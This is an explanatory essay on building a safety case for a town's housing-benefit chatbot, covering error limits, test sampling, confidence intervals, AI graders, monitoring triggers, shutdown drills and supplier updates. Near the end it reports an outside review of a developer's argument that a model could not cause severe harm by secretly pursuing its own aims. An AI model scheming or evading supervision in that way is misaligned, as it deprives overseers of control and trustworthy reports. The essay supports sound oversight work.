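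*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the common division into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts, such as test results. The argument gives the reason for thinking the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose the assistant makes no serious errors in 300 test answers, and the town claims that it rarely misleads residents. The town then has to argue that the 300 questions resemble those residents will ask, that the markers can recognise a wrong answer, and that residents will use the version that was tested. If any of these is false, the test result is still correct but no longer supports the claim.

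The head of the office writes this top claim:

> From 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028, the assistant, in its January 2027 version and settings, gives a seriously wrong answer to fewer than 1 in 100 questions about housing benefit. The same limit applies to questions from residents who write in a second language, and to questions from residents in urgent need.

She counts an answer as seriously wrong if a resident who followed it could lose at least a month's benefit or miss a binding deadline. That includes answers that leave out a decisive condition. A wrong room number for the benefits office doesn't count.

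A limit of 1 per cent allows 500 wrong answers a year out of 50,000. Some residents will check the answer or ask a clerk, so fewer than 500 would come to harm. The town council should still see the figure of 500 before it approves the launch, because "99 per cent accurate" would make the risk seem much smaller.

### Claims, evidence and duties

The top claim depends on nine sub-claims. The last column separates what the law already requires for this use from what the town does voluntarily.

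| Sub-claim | Evidence | Owner | Expires | Article | Status for this use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant explains rules and assesses nobody | Supplier's written statement of purpose; 100 test questions that it should pass to a clerk | Legal officer | New terms, new task or final Commission guidelines | AI Act, 5 and 6 | Ban on prohibited practices binding; keeping this record is good practice |
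| Staff know where the assistant tends to fail | Training that uses its real mistakes | Head of benefits | After a year; at once for new staff | AI Act, 4 | Measures to support AI literacy binding; this form of training is good practice |
| Residents know they are dealing with AI | Screenshots from a phone and a computer | Web editor | Any redesign | AI Act, 50(1) | Binding on the supplier; the town's check is good practice |
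| The town handles residents' data lawfully | Data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not needing one | IT manager, with advice from the data protection officer | Change of data or supplier | GDPR, 35 | Binding if the processing is likely to be high-risk |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 answers are seriously wrong | Test on randomly chosen enquiries | Head of benefits | New model, instructions or benefit rules; otherwise after a year | AI Act, 9 and 15 | Good practice; both articles bind providers of high-risk systems |
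| The limit also holds for second-language and urgent questions | Two further sets of enquiries | Equality officer | As above | AI Act, 27(1)(c) and (d) | Good practice |
| Reviewers notice serious errors | Planted errors | Reviewers' supervisor | After three months | AI Act, 26(2) | Good practice |
| The town can find faults and stop the assistant | Weekly review, logs, complaints and a switch-off drill | Duty manager | After six months | AI Act, 26(5) and (6) | Good practice |
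| A new model passes the test before residents use it | Notice clause in the contract; repeat test | IT manager | Each new version | None | Good practice |

If the assistant began to assess residents' own entitlement, the duties on oversight, monitoring and risks to particular groups would normally apply to the town from 2 December 2027.

Evidence can go out of date even if the software stays the same. When new rent limits take effect in January 2028, the previous year's marks for questions about rent limits will no longer count as evidence, and the office will have to test those questions again.

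### Drawing and marking the questions

The office collects a year of real enquiries from e-mails, telephone calls and the service counter. It removes names but does not correct the spelling or fill in missing details, because a tidied question is easier to answer. It takes only one question per resident, because questions from the same person often concern the same problem and the assistant tends to get them all right or all wrong. Ten such questions therefore provide less information than ten from different people. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which standard error bars were unreliable for small tests with such clusters, even after the usual correction.

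About a tenth of the enquiries come from people writing in a second language, and another tenth mention an urgent need such as an eviction notice. The office therefore uses stratified sampling, drawing one set at random from all enquiries, one from second-language enquiries and one from urgent ones.

Only the random set can measure the overall error rate. Suppose the assistant gets 3 of 300 random questions (1 per cent) and 15 of 300 second-language questions (5 per cent) seriously wrong. Combining the two sets gives 3 per cent, which overstates the error rate for residents as a whole and understates it for those writing in a second language.

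Caseworkers write down the correct answer to each question before they see the assistant's reply, so that a fluent reply does not influence them. One caseworker marks every reply. A second marks a random 20% of them without seeing the first caseworker's marks, and a third settles disagreements. If the first two often disagree about what counts as serious, the office has to improve its definition before it uses the results.

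### What 300 answers can show

Using 300 answers is tempting because one caseworker can mark them in 25 hours, at five minutes each. Before anyone sees a result, the office works out what the possible results would mean.

| Serious errors | Plausible true rate | Seriously wrong answers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 300 random questions | Below about 1% | Up to about 500 of 50,000 |
| 6 in 300 random questions | 0.9–4.3% | 460–2,150 of 50,000 |
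| 0 in 30 second-language questions | Below 9.5% | Up to 475 of 5,000 |
| 1 in 30 second-language questions | 0.6–16.7% | 30–830 of 5,000 |

The first row follows from a short calculation. If the true rate of serious errors were 1 per cent, the chance of finding none in 300 answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the test finds none, the town can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero.

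The textbook formula for error bars would imply that. Its interval is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions. With no errors, p is zero and so is the margin. Bowyer and colleagues show that the formula also does badly in less extreme cases. With 100 questions, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time.

They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian method. With z = 1.96, the Wilson limits are:

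(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 errors in 300, this method gives 0.9 to 4.3 per cent, while the textbook formula gives 0.4 to 3.6 per cent. Using the textbook formula would understate the worst plausible case by about 350 wrong answers a year. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least the stated confidence level but tends to be wider than necessary, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

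The last two rows show why the second-language set has to be large. A random sample of 300 questions would contain only about 30 second-language questions. If the assistant got 5 per cent of these residents' questions seriously wrong, there would be more than a one-in-five chance that the 30 would include no serious errors, and the town could then report a perfect score for the group it was most worried about.

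### Fixing the pass mark

A pass mark of no serious errors in 300 would reject many good products. An assistant with a true serious-error rate of 1 in 500, well within the limit, has only a 55 per cent chance of passing one set and about a 16 per cent chance of passing all three.

The office therefore chooses 1,000 questions per set and allows up to four serious errors in each. Four errors in 1,000 support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the serious-error rate is below 1 per cent, but five do not. The assistant with a rate of 1 in 500 now passes each set about 95 per cent of the time, and all three about 85 per cent of the time.

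Some of the randomly sampled questions also belong in the other two sets, so the office needs about 2,800 questions in all. Marking them takes about 280 hours, including the second caseworker's share. That is seven weeks of one person's work, a noticeable burden for a small office, but answering 50,000 ten-minute telephone calls would take more than 8,300 hours.

The head of the office signs and dates the pass mark before the test begins. If the assistant makes five serious errors in a set, she may not add questions to improve the percentage or reclassify an error as less serious. The supplier can fix the fault, and the assistant is then tested on new questions.

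### Compared with what?

A supplier could fairly object that nobody holds the clerks to 1 in 100. The office can compare the clerks with the assistant by taking 300 of the e-mail enquiries, removing the signatures from the clerks' old replies and mixing those replies with the assistant's. The caseworkers then mark them all without knowing which are which, using the rules that applied when the clerk replied.

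Suppose the clerks got nine questions seriously wrong and the assistant six, including three that both got seriously wrong. The comparison then depends on the nine questions that only one side got seriously wrong, six for the clerks and three for the assistant. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time, so the office has learned very little about which is better.

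Lee, Zhu and colleagues base a safety case on this kind of comparison for situations where nobody knows the right answer. Their example is a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that the new process is no worse and that inconsistency is below their 5 per cent limit.

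The conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. If the percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, the difference between them is less than half a tender. The Wilson interval for 2.8 per cent is about 1.3 to 6.1 per cent, which extends past the limit. Two reviewers can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't establish accuracy. The benefits office can check accuracy more easily, because housing rules usually determine a right answer.

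Even if the clerks have a higher error rate, there is good reason to hold the assistant to a stricter limit. A clerk who misremembers a deadline misinforms that day's callers, and a colleague may notice, whereas the assistant may give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks until somebody corrects it.

### Letting a machine do the marking

After 280 hours of marking, someone will suggest using another language model to mark the answers. That model can mark thousands in an afternoon, but it makes mistakes, and its raw error rate is misleading.

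Two figures describe such a grader. Its sensitivity is the share of seriously wrong answers that it flags, here 80 per cent. Its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it correctly lets through, here 98 per cent. Suppose the grader flags 5 per cent of 10,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 308 | 77 | 385 |
| Acceptable | 192 | 9,423 | 9,615 |
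| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The true rate is about 3.8 per cent, because the 192 false alarms outnumber the 77 errors that the grader missed. The office sees only the bottom row, but it can work backwards with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out step by step:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

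With these figures, the result is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.78, or about 3.8 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to the share of correct answers, so the terms sensitivity and specificity are swapped there relative to their use here.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the two figures that go into it. Specificity matters most when errors are rare, because nearly all the answers are acceptable and wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than there are real errors. With a specificity of 99 per cent instead of 98, the corrected rate would be 5.1 per cent. With 96 per cent it would be 1.3 per cent, and with 95 per cent it would be zero, since false alarms alone could account for every flag.

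To measure these figures, caseworkers have to mark some answers themselves. Suppose they check the grader on 25 seriously wrong answers, some of them from earlier trials, and 500 acceptable ones. The grader then marks 5,000 new answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty gives an interval of roughly 2 to 6 per cent for the true rate of serious errors. If the caseworkers had instead marked 525 random answers and found 20 serious errors, the interval would have been 2.5 to 5.8 per cent, so for a single test the grader saves them no work.

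It could still be worthwhile over a year of monitoring, when the office can reuse the same check many times, but only if the check remains valid. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that their corrected estimate stays unbiased even if the new answers contain a different share of errors from the answers used for the check. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the two sets can badly distort the estimate, especially if the grader is weak. These findings are compatible because the correction accounts for a change in the share of errors, but not for a grader that has become worse at spotting them. That could easily happen with questions in halting German, so the office should measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for these questions.

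*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends another correction, prediction-powered inference. People and the machine both mark a random sample of the answers, and the average gap between their marks corrects the machine's result for the full set. If the machine finds errors in 5 per cent of all the answers, but finds 1.5 percentage points more than people do in the sample, the corrected estimate is 3.5 per cent.

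Arawjo also warns against the common shortcut of reporting that the machine and people mostly agree, then treating the machine's marks as correct. In his simulations with numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect". His free software requires at least 15 human marks to calculate anything. That is far too few for a safety claim, because after 15 answers without an error the true error rate could still be as high as 18 per cent.

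The office decides to leave the launch test to caseworkers and use the machine to search live answers for possible faults. About six in ten of its flags would be real errors, so they are worth a clerk's time to check. The office also keeps reading randomly chosen answers because the machine misses 77 errors.

### From the test to live use

Old enquiries may differ from what people type into a chat window, and Smart Check's pilot showed how much results can change when a system is used on new applicants. For the first four weeks, the town therefore offers the assistant to one website visitor in four and expects about 960 questions. Residents who take part leave a telephone number. A clerk reads every answer by the next working day and calls anyone who received a seriously wrong one.

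The office can use the same pass mark as in the test, because a sample of 960 answers with four serious errors still supports the claim. The office also compares the questions with its test sets. If the share from people writing in a second language has risen from one in ten to one in five, the overall rate from the test no longer describes the assistant's users.

After the pilot, two clerks read a random sample of 100 answers each week, which takes about eight hours. Their supervisor plants two seriously wrong answers in each sample. After six months the clerks have seen about 50 planted errors. If they caught 40, their true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent.

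The reviewers are imperfect graders too, so their results need the same kind of correction. Suppose they find 20 serious errors in 2,600 real answers in those six months, or 0.8 per cent, and the supervisor confirms each one. If the reviewers catch 80 per cent of serious errors, the answers probably contained 25. If they catch 67 per cent, the answers probably contained about 30, or 1.15 per cent, and the assistant has exceeded the limit even though the reviewers' figure is below it.

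For each answer, the log records the question, the passages the search found, the reply, the model version and whether a clerk took over. The office keeps these records for a year and then deletes them. A resident who complains gets an answer from a clerk within two working days.

To find misled residents who never complain, the office asks everyone who misses a deadline where they got their information. If three people in a month name the assistant, a clerk can look up what it told them.

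### When to switch it off

The duty manager needs clear rules for when to stop the assistant. If even one answer reveals another resident's data, the manager shuts down the whole assistant the same day. If an answer contributes to someone losing a home or a month's benefit, the manager stops the assistant from answering questions on that topic.

The weekly review has two numerical triggers. The first is four serious errors in one week's 100 answers. If the true error rate were at the 1 per cent limit, this would happen by chance about once a year. If the rate rose to 5 per cent, the trigger would have about a three-in-four chance of catching it each week.

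The first trigger would take about seven weeks on average to detect a smaller rise, to 2 per cent, so the second trigger is 20 serious errors in a quarter. The second trigger has a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm if the rate is at the limit, and about a 90 per cent chance of going off if the rate has doubled. These calculations assume that the reviewers catch every error, so the office should lower both triggers if the planted errors show that the reviewers miss some.

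Staff might not dare to apply a shutdown rule, because switching the assistant off would send about 200 questions a working day to the telephone line. At ten minutes each, these would keep more than four clerks busy all day. The town can therefore switch off one topic at a time. Twice a year it also practises a full shutdown for an hour, to check that the notice appears, the telephone number works and somebody answers.

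### When the supplier changes the model

Lee, Zhu and colleagues identify supplier updates as one of the main differences between AI and older engineering. An aircraft's software stays the same after certification, but a language model's supplier may change the model without telling the organisations that use it.

Even with a high-risk system, a provider that plans for new models from the start may be able to switch models without a new conformity assessment. The Act does not count changes as "substantial modifications" if the provider planned for them in its original assessment.

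The town relies on its contract instead. The supplier must give 30 days' notice of a new model and keep the old one available during that time. The IT manager also checks the version number in the log every morning. If it has changed without notice, clerks take over the questions about deadlines and entitlement until the office has tested the new version.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues offer a template for this situation, whose top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update". One piece of supporting evidence is that the new version shows no statistically significant decline compared with the old one. This is a weak condition when the test is small. Suppose both versions answer the same 300 questions, and the new one makes five serious errors that the old one did not and fixes none of the old one's errors. The usual two-sided test would not find that difference statistically significant,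 but at that rate the new version would give over 800 more seriously wrong answers a year.

The new version should therefore have to pass the original test regardless of how the old version did, with no more than four serious errors in each set of 1,000. Comparing the versions question by question still helps show what has changed. If both versions make three serious errors but the new one's all concern appeal deadlines, the supplier has probably introduced a fault that the totals don't show.

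Full marking would take 280 hours per update. If the supplier changes models four times a year, that would take one person 28 weeks a year. The office can save some time by first running a short set of questions that earlier versions got wrong, and rejecting the update if old faults return. It can also skip every second update, if the supplier allows that. But it can't make the same claim about a version that residents will use unless it runs the full test on that version.

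### Paper safety

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson of MIT, who examined them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). As Hawkins summarizes her objections, people arguing that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence, which is confirmation bias. They also often write the argument when the system is finished and nobody wants to change it, so it can become a paperwork exercise.

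The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to Parallel Project Training's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A benefits office could make the same assumption about an assistant that neighbouring towns had used for two years without a scandal.

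MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* states that Haddon-Cave's report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave also concluded, in a passage that Hawkins quotes, that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. His report is therefore better evidence against bad safety cases than against safety cases in general.

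Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support the use of safety cases, reject the premise that people write them only at the end of development, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible concern. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case without confirmation bias.

Hawkins asks developers to look for counter-evidence as they write their argument, listing at each step whatever could undermine it. They then answer each challenge by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, adding grounds for confidence, or arranging safeguards and monitoring during use. The challenges stay on record afterwards, so a later reader can see what the developers knew. Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified insulin pump. The example makes the steps clear,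 but it can't show that teams using them find more hazards.

In the town's file, the record might begin like this:

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| In an early trial, the assistant gave last year's rent limit three times | The web editor removed the old pages; the office tested again with new questions; the failed trial stays in the file |
| Residents leave out facts that change the answer, as patients did in the medical trial | The office watches 100 residents use the assistant and scores what they decide to do |
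| People who telephone may ask about different things from people who write | Clerks note callers' questions for a month, and the office adds them before it draws the sets |
| Reviewers may stop reading carefully, even if they know the assistant's faults, as the hiring and lending experiment suggests | The supervisor plants errors and reports the catch rate |

Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the recent work on AI safety cases for starting too late. A case that rests on tests of a finished model shows only that the tests found no problem. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not merely because test flights did not crash. A town can't redesign a language model, but it can decide early which topics the assistant covers, which pages it searches and when a clerk takes over. The file should therefore begin before the tender,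 when a bad finding can still change what the town buys.

People who write the challenges themselves will go easy on some of their own assumptions, so somebody else has to read the file. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what an outside reader can find. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They praised the argument's clarity but found that it did not define severe harm, specify which parts of the company would use the model, or justify how long the conclusion would remain valid.

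The argument also assumed that people under normal supervision cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers pointed to a strong counter-example, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. The outage was widely reported, so the developers could have found this example themselves.

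That review took about four months of one person's working time, which is too much for a housing-benefit chatbot. Two neighbouring towns could instead exchange files and lend each other an experienced caseworker for three days. Each visiting caseworker would check the definition of a serious error, mark 50 answers herself and look for questions the test missed. Her report should go to the town council unedited. The head of the office chose the assistant and would have to explain the wasted money if it failed, so someone else should decide whether it goes live.
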